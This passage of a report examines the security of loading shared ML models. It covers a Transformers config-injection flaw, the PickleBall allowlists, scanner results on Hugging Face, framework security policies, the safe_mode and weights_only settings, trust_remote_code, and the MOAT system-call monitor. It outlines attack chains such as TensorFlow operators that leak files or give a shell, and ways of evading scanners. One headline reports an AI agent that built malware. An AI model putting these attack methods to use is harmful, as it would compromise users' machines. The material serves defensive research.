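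The developers of all three have since restricted the permitted names, and Unit 42 had found no attacks through these flaws by December 2025. Judging by Unit 42's descriptions, NeMo's fix is the most thorough. A name that begins with NeMo's own package can still lead to an operating-system function, because NeMo's code imports operating-system modules, so NeMo also imports the named object and checks where it actually comes from. Hydra's developers added a list of forbidden names, but Unit 42 could easily evade it by reaching the same functions under other names. Other libraries may have the same flaw, since Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way.

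### The Hugging Face flaw of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the security company Pluto Security disclosed CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported that a routine model load could run an attacker's code without a warning. The attack worked even with `trust_remote_code` off, the default, which is supposed to stop a repository's own Python code from running.

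Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces the sequence:

1. Transformers downloads the model's JSON configuration and copies every field into an object in memory, including fields meant only for internal use.
2. One internal field selects the code for attention, the operation with which a language model relates the parts of a text to each other.
3. If the field's value looks like the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers assumes that the repository holds a kernel, a package of fast code for that operation.
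4. Transformers downloads the package and imports it, and Python runs the package's start-up code during the import.

The developers had anticipated part of this. When Transformers read a configuration, it replaced the public version of the field with the caller's choice. It removed the internal version, which selected the code, when saving a configuration but not when reading one. The Skops developers had made much the same mistake.

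The vulnerable versions run from 4.56.0, released in August 2025, through 5.2.x. MITRE's official record, *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0, but Pluto Security found that the route from the configuration to the kernel loader did not exist before 4.56.0. The attack also required an optional package called `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period that Pluto Security counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions. The larger figure, which press coverage repeated, therefore greatly overstates the exposure. Even the smaller figure is only a rough guide, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

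Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on March 4, 2026, three months before the public disclosure. This version blocks the internal field and a similar one. It also requires the user to turn on `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would prefer an allowlist, because a list of forbidden fields works only if the developers think of every dangerous field in advance.

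*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) later reported three related CVEs in diffusers, another Hugging Face library, that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (CERT/CC, 2026) described a less serious flaw. Transformers saved a repository's Python file to disk before asking for the user's consent, but did not run the file without that consent.

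Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated container with no credentials from the host machine, little access to files and no outbound network connection. This is the only measure here that takes away the user's privileges. CVE-2026-4372 would still have let an attacker's code run inside such a container if the package was already there, but that code could not have read the user's cloud passwords or sent them anywhere.

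### PickleBall: an allowlist for each library

A loader with one fixed allowlist rejects models that use a library's own classes, as flair's models do. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, generates a separate allowlist for each library. This works because a legitimate pickle needs only the functions and classes that rebuild a particular kind of object, and PickleBall can identify most of them from the library's source code. The person loading the model must trust the library and know which class to expect.

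PickleBall first analyzes the library without running it:

1. It puts the model's class in a queue of classes to examine.
2. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the pickle to import and call the function that the method returns. It adds the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
3. If a class has no such method, PickleBall permits the pickle to import it. It adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
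4. It repeats this until the queue is empty, examining each class only once.

The resulting policy has two lists, one of names a pickle may import and a shorter one of functions it may call. Because the lists are separate, a pickle can refer to a class without gaining permission to call every function on the longer list.

A modified Pickle Machine then enforces the policy while the model loads. It blocks calls to functions that aren't on the shorter list. If the file imports a name that isn't on the longer list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and continues, raising a security error only if something later uses the dummy. A model can therefore load even if the analysis missed some names, which is useful because the file may include leftover training records that aren't needed for predictions.

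Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), which made the same predictions as when loaded without restrictions. PickleBall and PyTorch's `weights_only` both stopped all 84 malicious models, but `weights_only` loaded only 157 of the benign ones (62.3%). PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to generate a policy for each library, and enforcing the policy added a median of 1.75% to loading time.

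PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who knows about it. Of the 84 malicious models, 82 came from collections that other researchers had already detected. The team made the other two to evade scanners, which search for known dangerous functions. None was written to get past PickleBall's policies, which also permit much more than the models need. A model from the CONCH library imports three names, but the CONCH policy permits 822. Every policy allows calls to at least 61 functions, but no library's models used more than 11. An attacker might combine permitted functions into something harmful, which is how the second Keras flaw worked. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they know of no such attack on PickleBall.

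### The cost of refusing a fifth of benign models

PickleBall loaded every model from 11 of the 16 libraries. Of the 51 models it refused, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a popular family of programs for recognizing objects in pictures. It refused 36 of the 51 models for the newer version and eight of the 12 for the older one. Many of these files use inconsistent names for the same class, sometimes with the library's name in front and sometimes without, so the names don't match the policy. Better engineering could probably solve this. Attributes that a program adds to a model after creating it are harder to handle, because they may not appear in the library's class definition.

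The burden of false refusals also depends on how rare malicious models are. Ali and Case's scan found about four malicious models in every 10,000 on Hugging Face. If pickle models had the same rate and PickleBall refused a fifth of the benign ones, a user who tried 10,000 models would get about 2,000 false refusals and four correct ones. The test sample overrepresents difficult libraries, so there might be fewer false refusals in practice, but nearly all refusals would still be mistakes.

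People who see 500 false alarms for each real one are likely to start overriding them. A high refusal rate can therefore undo some of the protection, because a user who reloads a refused model with ordinary pickle gives it full permissions. flair's developers chose to do this for all their users. Refusals would be less of a problem if users could load the refused model in an isolated process.

PickleBall is also not yet fully automatic. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each, because their analysis tool could not handle some Python features.

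### What the scanners reported

Model scanners examine files before anyone loads them. Hugging Face runs Picklescan for pickle files, the general antivirus program ClamAV, and commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. It displays the most severe verdict as the final label.

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded test files for their six flaws with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. They did not try to disguise the files. They also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, with a malicious one, and with none.

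| Test file | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, dangerous function named as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, reuse of trusted code | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer in the old format | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, malicious Lambda layer in the new format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, the two flaws in field checks | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
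| Skops, pickle loaded through the fallback | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer (both formats) | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer (both formats) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

None of the scanners supported the Skops format. Protect AI's scanner reported "No issue" for files it could not analyze, so Hugging Face labeled the two malicious Skops files "Safe". Hugging Face had introduced Skops as a more secure way to share models.

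ClamAV found nothing in any of the files. Picklescan classified all of them as "not a pickle", including a pickle with a Skops file extension. When the researchers renamed that file with a usual pickle extension, Picklescan flagged it.

Scanners also make the opposite error by flagging harmless Lambda layers. By April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Its scanner marks every Lambda layer as suspicious, whatever the layer does, so the total is not a count of malicious models.

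Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners on their own collection. ModelScan, which searches a file for forbidden functions, missed nine of the 84 malicious models and flagged 16 of the 252 benign ones. Five of the nine used functions missing from its list, and three fetched further harmful content through a harmless-looking function. ModelTracer watches a model while it loads and alerts on any of four system calls. It raised no false alarms but missed 40 malicious models, partly because it does not monitor file reads and writes.

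An attacker can also put harmful code outside the model file. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 JFrog found a malicious repository that contained no parameters. Hugging Face gave no warning about it but disabled it the same day.

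## What do framework developers promise, and what do users believe?

Framework developers promise very little about models from strangers. The developers of TensorFlow, PyTorch and llama.cpp advise users to run such models in a sandbox, which users have to set up themselves. Users often expect more. In a small survey, most people who worried about code execution when loading a Keras model stopped worrying once the `safe_mode` setting was on.

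### Four security policies

A project's security policy describes how to report a flaw. Many policies also list problems that the developers don't consider flaws, and reporting one of these may not lead to a fix or a warning to users. The table compares the policies of three frameworks and the inference engine vLLM. The PyTorch policy is the version released with PyTorch 2.6, and the Keras policy dates from November 2023.

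| Software | What the developers trust | What they accept as a vulnerability | What they leave to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | The model, and the network around its server | A flaw in a use they describe as safe | Sandboxing untrusted models, keeping customers apart |
| PyTorch | The model's code, and the network between machines | No definition, but the risks in their usage advice don't count | Choosing a safe format, sandboxing, judging each source |
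| Keras | No statement | No statement | No statement |
| vLLM | The network between machines, and the cache directories | Flaws in four grades of severity | Firewalls, a proxy in front of the server, care with models |

Keras's volunteer maintainers ask people to report flaws privately, with steps to reproduce them, and to allow 90 days for a fix. They don't describe what users can safely load, so the documentation of `safe_mode` is the nearest thing to a promise.

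vLLM's developers refer users to PyTorch's policy for advice on models. vLLM belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, and according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) its security philosophy inherits some key attributes from PyTorch. The developers rate code execution by a remote attacker without an account as critical, and denial of service as moderate.

In their security guide, vLLM's developers assume that nobody untrusted can write to its cache directories. vLLM loads the contents without checking their integrity, and loading some of the formats can run code. The developers also document that the API key, a password for the server, doesn't protect every address. Anyone who can reach the server can run the model without a key by sending the request to `/invocations`. The developers advise operators to install a proxy that blocks every address they don't intend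 to offer.

### Why TensorFlow's developers call models programs

A TensorFlow model is a computation graph, which is a set of connected operations. TensorFlow executes the graph much as Python executes a script. Some operations read and write files, so a malicious graph can do harm without exploiting a bug. TensorFlow's developers conclude that using an untrusted model is "equivalent to running untrusted code".

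A checkpoint stores a model's values without the graph, and how dangerous it is depends on the user's program. For example, if the program builds a file path from text stored in the checkpoint, whoever wrote the checkpoint can choose which file the program opens.

TensorFlow's developers accept a flaw as a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use they describe as safe. Suppose the photo-labeling service runs a trustworthy classifier on TensorFlow. A memory error in reading a PNG would count, but the same error in reading a JPEG would not, because PNG is on the developers' list of safe formats and JPEG isn't. Errors that only a malicious model can trigger don't count either, so anyone reporting memory corruption that a model can trigger has to demonstrate an exploit against a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

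An operator who runs several customers' models on one server is responsible for keeping the models apart, and the developers don't regard a missing barrier between them as a vulnerability. Nor do they count it as a vulnerability when one model brings down the whole server, because models can exhaust resources in many ways and operators can set limits. But they say that compiling a model with the recommended functions of XLA, a compiler for models, and JAX, a numerical library, should be safe.

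This position is consistent, because fixing bugs cannot make a stranger's program safe to run. However, it relies on users to sandbox models themselves. The developers link to Google's general advice on sandboxing, but TensorFlow still starts with all the user's permissions, so a user who ignores the advice has no protection from a malicious model.

### How the promise about `weights_only` changed

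PyTorch's developers also call models programs, but they offer a restricted loader and have become more cautious about it. Their security policy for version 1.13.1, *Reporting Security Issues*, was seven lines long and covered only reporting. In an older manual page, they warned that the loading function used insecure pickle unless the user turned on the restricted loader with `weights_only`. In the policy for version 2.6, they called this setting "secure to our knowledge", though with a much larger attack surface than safetensors.

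The researcher who found the first bypass, CVE-2025-32434, cited this kind of assurance. In the advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, the researcher argues that people turn the setting on because they know loading without it is unsafe. In October 2025, PyTorch's developers added the setting's limitations to both the policy and the manual. The newer manual page, PyTorch's *torch.load*, lists the setting as on by default but still warns, "Never load data from an untrusted source."

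A security boundary is a barrier whose failure the maintainers treat as a vulnerability and promise to fix. `weights_only` meets that definition because PyTorch's developers fixed both known bypasses, but they still advise users not to depend on it. The two positions are compatible if the setting is a second line of defense, for cases where an attacker has taken over a source that the user had good reason to trust.

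Elsewhere in PyTorch, the developers treat code execution as normal operation. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* covers code execution through deserialization in the distributed functions of PyTorch 2.4.1 and earlier. Several parties dispute the entry because they say this is intended behavior, and the entry links to the part of PyTorch's policy that warns users about these functions.

### The dispute over `safe_mode`

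Keras's documentation says `safe_mode` blocks unsafe Lambda layers, and warns that loading a model with it off can lead to arbitrary code execution. A reader could easily infer that turning it on prevents this. The documentation also says the setting applies only to the newer Keras file format, and Keras ignored it without warning for files in the older HDF5 format.

Digregorio and colleagues reported this silent failure to Google's Open Source Security Team, which coordinates reports for projects affiliated with Google. The team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary. It had changed its view while handling their previous report, which was about the reuse of Keras's own functions. The team thought a truly safe mode for this purpose isn't possible in Python, and that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name". It also said that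 it did not speak for the Keras developers, who might disagree.

In GitHub's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the reporter says they first emailed the address in Keras's security policy, got no answer, and then reached the developers through GitHub's private reporting system. The reporter had suggested that Keras raise an error when someone combined `safe_mode` with an HDF5 file. Keras's developers went further and extended the restrictions to the older HDF5 format. Google, which issues CVE numbers, assigned one to the flaw, although its own security team had declined to fix it.

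The reporter also asked several colleagues, all security researchers who regularly reached the finals of DEF CON's hacking contest, what they would expect in this situation. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The test was informal, but it suggests that expertise and careful reading weren't enough to prevent the misunderstanding.

Keras's developers have not always announced security fixes. In February 2024, someone reported through huntr that Keras could run a pickle hidden in a parameter file. The report was apparently unsuccessful, but the developers fixed the problem in January 2025 without an advisory or a CVE. Users of older versions therefore had no official notice that `safe_mode` had failed to protect them.

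Researchers have continued to report bypasses as vulnerabilities. *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), from the security company HiddenLayer, describes a Keras model that ran a malicious payload with `safe_mode` on. Keras's developers acknowledged the report within two days. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a layer in Keras 3.13.0 that loads a separate TensorFlow saved model regardless of the `safe_mode` setting. TensorFlow's developers tell users to treat such a file as a program, so a Keras user who relied on `safe_mode` could still run an untrusted program.

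### What 53 practitioners believed

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about loading shared models. They recruited people through social media and direct contact, without revealing that the survey was about security. Sixty-two people completed it, and the results cover only the 53 who had experience of loading or sharing models. The main field was machine learning or AI for 33 of them and security for nine.

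Respondents rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running each of four short scripts. Two scripts loaded a Keras model, one with `safe_mode` off and one with it on. The other two loaded a PyTorch model, with `weights_only` varied in the same way. Respondents explained any discomfort by picking reasons from a list or writing their own.

| Script | Mean comfort | Worried about code execution |
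|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 (83.0%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 (24.5%) |

Users can reasonably feel somewhat more comfortable, since both settings block the simplest attacks. It is more worrying that so many stopped seeing code execution as a risk. Half of the eight respondents who still worried about it with `safe_mode` on were security specialists. Of the 44 respondents from other fields, 40 did not list code execution as a concern.

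Both unprotected scripts can run arbitrary code, and the PyTorch script uses ordinary pickle, yet 16 fewer people worried about it than about the other. The parameter names may explain part of this difference, because `safe_mode=False` sounds unsafe, whereas `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about what to load. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that the names may also explain why `weights_only` increased respondents' comfort less than `safe_mode` did. Another possible reason is that respondents knew they would have to supply the model's code separately, perhaps from a shared source, and saw that as another risk.

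The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks each person's change in rating by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases by more than chance would explain. The p-value was about 0.000000003 for `safe_mode` and 0.0054 for `weights_only`, so chance is unlikely to explain either change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was 0.87 for `safe_mode` and 0.42 for `weights_only`.

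The test doesn't show whether these 53 people resemble other users, and Digregorio and colleagues call their findings indicative, not representative. The survey also can't isolate the effect of the name `safe_mode`, because respondents didn't see the same setting under a neutral name, and some may have known what it does or read its documentation. A comfort rating doesn't show whether someone would load a stranger's model on a work computer.

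Of the 53 respondents, 39 (73.6%) also said that using a model hub with a built-in security scanner, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable. Yet Hugging Face had labeled two of the team's own malicious files "Safe".

### What `trust_remote_code` permits

A model with a new kind of attention or an unusual way of preparing its inputs may need code that the user's library doesn't contain. Its author can put that code in the model's repository, next to the parameters. `trust_remote_code` is the setting in Hugging Face's Transformers library that allows such code to run. It works as follows:

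1. The user asks Transformers to load a model by the name of its repository.
2. Transformers finds that the model needs Python files from the repository, often with names that begin with `modeling_` or `configuration_`.
3. If the user has turned the setting on, Transformers downloads and imports those files, and Python runs them with all the user's permissions.

For example, DeepSeek-R1, a widely used language model, came with a configuration file written in Python. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub repositories, has a similar setting called `trust_repo`.

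Unlike `safe_mode`, `trust_remote_code` removes protection when turned on, and its name describes the risk fairly well. However, a user who turns it on may also be trusting code that is added to the repository later. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who takes over a respected maintainer's account and adds malicious code to a repository that people already trust. Users can guard against this by pinning a revision, which means requesting one fixed version of the repository.

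### Custom code on five platforms

Siddiq and colleagues searched five platforms for repositories with code that can run while a model loads. They put the total at around 45,000, and their per-platform counts add up to 46,097. The table gives these counts and the safeguards they found in October 2025.

| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Share of the platform | Checks on uploads | Warnings |
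|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 1.74% | Automatic scans | Website warnings and file labels |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 3.20% | None documented | None documented |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 4.65% | None documented | Only after download |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | None documented | A prompt before loading |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | Review by maintainers | None documented |

None of the five had comprehensive sandboxing for custom code during loading. Hugging Face gives some organizations a verified badge, which confirms their identity but doesn't mean anyone has checked their code.

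The total is approximate. Siddiq and colleagues counted a repository if it had a `custom_code` tag or contained files with certain names, including `__init__.py`, which is common in Python projects. Some models probably appear more than once, because OpenCSG began copying repositories from other sites in 2024. They also traced which files the loading process could reach, and kept 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files they collected.

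They then searched those files for weaknesses and malicious patterns, but the results are poor evidence of actual attacks. One tool, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. About 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, a routine way to check assumptions in Python. YARA, a tool that looks for known malicious patterns, flagged 7.0%, but more than four fifths of its matches were for a 3D file format. The reason for caution is that the code in a repository, even a harmless one, runs with all the user's permissions.

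### What developers misunderstand about the setting

Siddiq and colleagues studied what developers think of these settings by searching GitHub, Stack Overflow, and the Hugging Face and PyTorch forums for `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`. They kept 612 relevant items, including 297 proposed code changes and 222 issues from GitHub. They then read each item and labeled the concerns it raised.

They found three recurring misconceptions:

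- Some developers believed that the setting only let the library read a model's metadata, when it actually lets the repository's code run.
- Others confused it with pinning a revision and thought that choosing a version also granted trust, or the reverse.
- Others assumed that it worked the same way for every type of model and every framework.

The first mistake is the most dangerous because a developer who makes it may turn on the setting without realizing that code will run. Confusing trust with pinning can also expose users to later changes in the repository.

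Many discussions were about getting a model to work. Some loading functions didn't pass the setting on to the code that needed it, and some cloud services didn't allow remote code. Developers who wanted to avoid the setting copied repositories and edited the files by hand, which could leave them with code that nobody maintained. Others asked the maintainers to add support for the model to the library so that nobody would need the setting.

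These discussions show what kinds of mistakes developers make, but not how common the mistakes are, because people who understand the setting and have no trouble with it rarely write about it. Deciding which discussions were relevant also involved judgment. Two researchers did this independently, with moderate agreement after allowing for chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.50), and a senior colleague settled their differences.

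### Who is responsible?

The maintainers mainly argue that no loading option can make untrusted code safe. Keras's history supports them, since researchers kept finding new bypasses after its developers fixed earlier ones. If maintainers called a loading option a security boundary, they would be making a promise they may be unable to keep. Many of them are also volunteers, and defining vulnerabilities narrowly lets them focus on bugs that put careful users at risk.

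The critics mostly accept the technical claim. They object that developers choose names and defaults that encourage people to rely on a barrier, and then disclaim responsibility when it fails. Digregorio and colleagues want developers to describe these features as hardening against known attacks and to avoid words such as "safe" and "secure". They also want insecure old formats to be off unless users explicitly turn them on.

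Official advice has encouraged the same reliance. In a 2024 note on malicious code in Keras models, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, recommended upgrading to Keras 2.13 or later and making sure `safe_mode` was not off. Google's security team later said not to rely on this setting.

Defaults matter most for people who never read a policy. Maintainers can improve a protection and still be honest about its limits. When PyTorch's developers turned on `weights_only` by default, after warning users since version 2.4, they protected people who had made no choice, though they don't guarantee that the setting will stop every attack. Similarly, Keras's repair for HDF5 files made its safety setting do more of what the name suggests, but didn't make untrusted models safe.

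The maintainers leave it to users to provide the sandbox, while Siddiq and colleagues argue that platforms should isolate untrusted custom code by default. The maintainers' approach works only if users set up sandboxes, and neither study reports how many do. Digregorio and colleagues argue that many users lack the knowledge or willingness to question a label such as "safe". Such users seem unlikely to set up a sandbox unprompted.

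CERT/CC suggests judging frameworks by what users reasonably assume. Someone who loads a pretrained model may expect it only to compute predictions, and not, for example, to contact another machine. CERT/CC wants developers to bring their policies and software closer to that expectation. A loading option can't guarantee that a model will meet it, because a model that loads without incident may still run harmful operations when someone uses it.

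## Can a running model be held to what each phase needs?

A short list of permitted actions seems to cover what most models need for loading and inference. MOAT, a monitor built to test this idea, records actions outside the list but doesn't stop them, and its developers haven't tested it on training. Sandboxes such as containers and virtual machines do block actions they don't permit, but they usually keep the same permissions in every phase. A sandboxed model that uses a GPU can still reach the GPU and often its driver on the host.

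### TensorFlow operators that can read files

A safe loader controls only what happens while a model file is being loaded into memory. If a TensorFlow graph contains operators that read files or use the network, they run later, when someone asks for a prediction.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, searched TensorFlow 2.15.0 for functions that remain in a saved model and found 1,083. They used 20 of them to build four attacks, which leaked a file, exposed the victim's IP address, ran arbitrary code and gave the attacker a shell on the victim's machine. Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and the scanner ModelScan detected none of the attacks.

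File access alone can be enough to take over an account. Digregorio and colleagues, who reused the four attacks, explain that one of them writes a Python file that takes the place of a widely used library, so the attacker's code runs the next time a program imports that library. Another adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the account. In the photo-labeling service, a model carrying such an attack could label every picture correctly while sending other users' photos to a stranger.

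Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, ran a similar search on TensorFlow 2.18.0 using a language model with several tools. The language model searched the source files for functions that persist in a saved model and classified each by whether it could read files, write files, send data or receive data. It also searched the documentation and the web for each function's purpose, because the aim was to find abilities that the purpose doesn't suggest. For example, a debugging function can send data to another machine, and a printing function can add text to a file. Nabeel and Starov checked the listed functions by hand and advise others to check the generated code examples, since some didn't fully work.

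Nabeel and Starov also propose using a language model for detection. After a model passes the ordinary scanners, the language model would search its graph for operators with any of the four abilities, then for suspicious sequences of them, such as listing a folder, reading a file from it and sending data out. It would give a verdict with an explanation. They report no detection or false-alarm rates for this method, and they still advise running untrusted models in a sandbox.

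Looking for the operators by name isn't enough. When Ali and Case tried the four attacks on newer scanners, ModelScan flagged two and ModelAudit flagged all four, but both raised the same alerts for harmless models containing those operators.

### How MOAT defines normal behavior

MOAT, which Digregorio and colleagues published in June 2026, monitors an attack's effects on the host, regardless of how the attack is written. It relies on models being less varied than ordinary programs. Two PyTorch classifiers load in much the same way, whereas a text editor and a web browser need different files and connections. One allowlist can therefore serve many models if they use the same framework and are in the same phase.

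The method has five steps:

1. Divide a model's life into loading, inference and training.
2. Translate system calls into actions that include their context. Reading the model file and reading the system's list of accounts use the same system call but count as different actions.
3. Run harmless models and record their actions in each phase. An analyst checks that an untrusted model couldn't abuse an action before adding it to the allowlist.
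4. Finish the framework's start-up work, such as importing libraries and checking for a GPU, before the phase begins.
5. Trace every system call from the start of the phase to its end, and flag any action that isn't on the allowlist.

Digregorio and colleagues built the allowlists from 600 models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. The allowlists cover loading and inference for PyTorch and Keras, and inference for TensorFlow. Each has 4 to 21 entries, drawn from a set of only 27. While loading a model, for example, PyTorch may read the Python installation and the model's folder, write to its own temporary files, print messages, read the system time and change settings of its own process. It may not open a network connection or start another program. These permissions are close to what the photo service needs when it loads its classifier.

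In the design, a violation can either raise an alert or halt the model. The version Digregorio and colleagues built only logs the violation, so it detects misuse but does not enforce least privilege. They present it as a scanner for checking a model before anyone relies on it.

Scanning after publication can come too late for some users. Ali and Case ran their own monitor, ModelShield, on Hugging Face until August 19, 2026. It detected one malicious model within an hour of its upload, but the model already had 126 downloads.

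### Error rates and running cost

Digregorio and colleagues tested MOAT on three collections, one of which they scored in two ways.

| Test | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 31 proofs of concept | Not applicable | None |
| 77,974 model files from Hugging Face | None | Unknown |
| 334 models from earlier work, relabeled | None of 275 | None of 59 |
| The same 334 models, original labels | None of 254 | 21 of 80 (26.2%) |

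The 31 proofs of concept combine ten attack routes with the four goals that Zhu and colleagues had chosen. The routes are Zhu and colleagues' technique, eight published CVEs and a Keras flaw that was not yet public. Digregorio and colleagues ran vulnerable versions or turned off the frameworks' protections, and they didn't adjust the allowlists after writing the attacks, so the test is a fair approximation of encountering a new flaw. But every goal requires a forbidden file or a network connection, so the results are weak evidence of protection against an attacker who stays within the permitted actions, for instance by tampering with other data in the same process.

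For the large test, the team collected 88,789 files from repositories updated in 2025 and set aside the 12% that needed extra packages. MOAT flagged 23 of the rest, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Nobody inspected the unflagged files, so the number of missed attacks is unknown. The test also covered only loading. Of the 41 malicious models ModelShield found in its spring 2026 scan, Ali and Case list 19 under execution rather than loading, which suggests that a loading-only scan can miss a large share.

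The 334 models come from the collection Kellas and colleagues used for PickleBall. Digregorio and colleagues relabeled 21 of its malicious models as benign because they do nothing to the host. Eighteen only print a message, and the other three contain code that fails or never runs. The new labels make sense for a monitor meant to detect harm. A model hub might prefer the original ones, since an author who can make a file print a message on loading can usually make it do something worse.

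ModelShield takes the opposite approach and looks for 195 known patterns of harmful behavior. On nearly the same collection, it also raised no false alarms, but it missed 37 of 84 malicious models. In 23 of the missed cases, the code ran without doing anything harmful, and most of the others couldn't run properly in the test environment. ModelShield also doesn't flag reading a sensitive file unless something harmful follows, and it missed one real upload for this reason. An allowlist like MOAT's should flag the read itself.

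MOAT adds little delay for a scanner. On a laptop without GPU computation, setup took between 0.13 and 2.27 seconds on average, depending on the framework and phase, and tracing added at most 3.22 seconds. The time added by tracing inference hardly depends on the model's size, because matrix operations make no system calls. Tracing takes longer when loading a larger file, because loading it requires more calls. MOAT interrupts the process at each system call, and Digregorio and colleagues recommend a faster tracing method for live use. ModelShield, which both loads and runs each model, took a median of 12.3 seconds.

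Digregorio and colleagues don't claim that MOAT can withstand deliberate evasion. A model might detect tracing and do nothing harmful while it lasts, although they know of no published model that does this. Ali and Case add that harmful code may wait for a certain input or a later time. These are weaknesses of testing a model in advance, and a monitor that stayed on during real use and blocked what it flagged could still catch the delayed action.

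### Is normal behavior predictable?

The evidence is good for ordinary models. Digregorio and colleagues used the same allowlists with PyTorch 2.5.1 and 2.9.1 and with Keras 3.8 and 3.12. They also installed ten more libraries without changing the allowlists, though they had to add those libraries to the start-up step.

MOAT relies heavily on that start-up step. One harmless language model triggered a false alarm in an older monitor, ModelTracer, because a library it imported tried to open a network socket. MOAT imports such libraries before tracing begins. Ali and Case also tested DynaHug, which learns normal behavior from the raw system calls of one kind of model. Trained on text-generation models, it flagged all 252 benign models in their test. The calls become predictable only after someone removes the start-up noise and groups the remaining calls into sensible actions. An analyst needs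 ten minutes to three hours to check each new action, and one or two working days to add a framework.

Custom operators are a harder case because a model's author may supply them as compiled code, which the framework loads into its own process. MOAT's published allowlists for Keras and TensorFlow permit execution of only the standard C library and `uname`, a small program that reports the type of system, so even a harmless custom operator would probably raise an alarm. Adding the operator to the allowlist would permit code that nobody has checked, although the monitor would still detect any files or connections the code opened. The 12% of files that the large test left out needed extra packages, so they may include many of the less predictable models.

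Just-in-time compilation, in which a framework generates faster code for a model while it runs, can cause similar trouble. Some compilers work entirely inside the process and must change memory protection to make new code executable, which the Keras and TensorFlow inference allowlists permit. Others write source code to disk, start a separate program to translate it and load the result. An attacker would use the same actions to install and run a program. Digregorio and colleagues list the framework versions, file formats and libraries they tested, but don't list just-in-time compilation or custom operators.

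A general allowlist can't define normal behavior for every model that fetches data. Digregorio and colleagues consider it suspicious if a model connects to a server while loading from a local file. That is reasonable for the photo classifier, but a model that looks up documents before answering has to make connections. Its owner would need to specify which addresses it may contact. To distinguish theft from ordinary traffic, ModelShield compares the number of bytes read from a file with the number sent over the network, allowing for common encodings. An attacker might defeat this by compressing the file or sending it in pieces.

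Training probably needs the longest allowlist, because a training job reads large datasets, saves its progress, starts extra processes and often communicates with other machines. MOAT's design includes training, but none of its five allowlists covers it.

### Putting the whole process in a sandbox

Sandboxes don't need to know what a normal model does. They restrict the whole process from outside, whichever part of it makes a request.

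A container gives a program its own view of files and networks but relies on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A system-call filter blocks system calls that aren't on its list. Google's gVisor sandbox puts a second kernel between the program and the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that gVisor handles most system calls itself, which reduces the program's contact with the host's kernel but makes the calls slower. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel.

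| Barrier | What stays exposed without a GPU | What a GPU adds |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | The host's GPU driver |
| System-call filter | Every permitted call, often for any file | Any driver commands the filter permits |
| gVisor | A limited set of calls to the host's kernel, and timing clues from shared files | Driver commands that gVisor passes on |
| Virtual machine | The software that runs the virtual machine | The GPU hardware and its connection to the processor, if the machine has a whole GPU |

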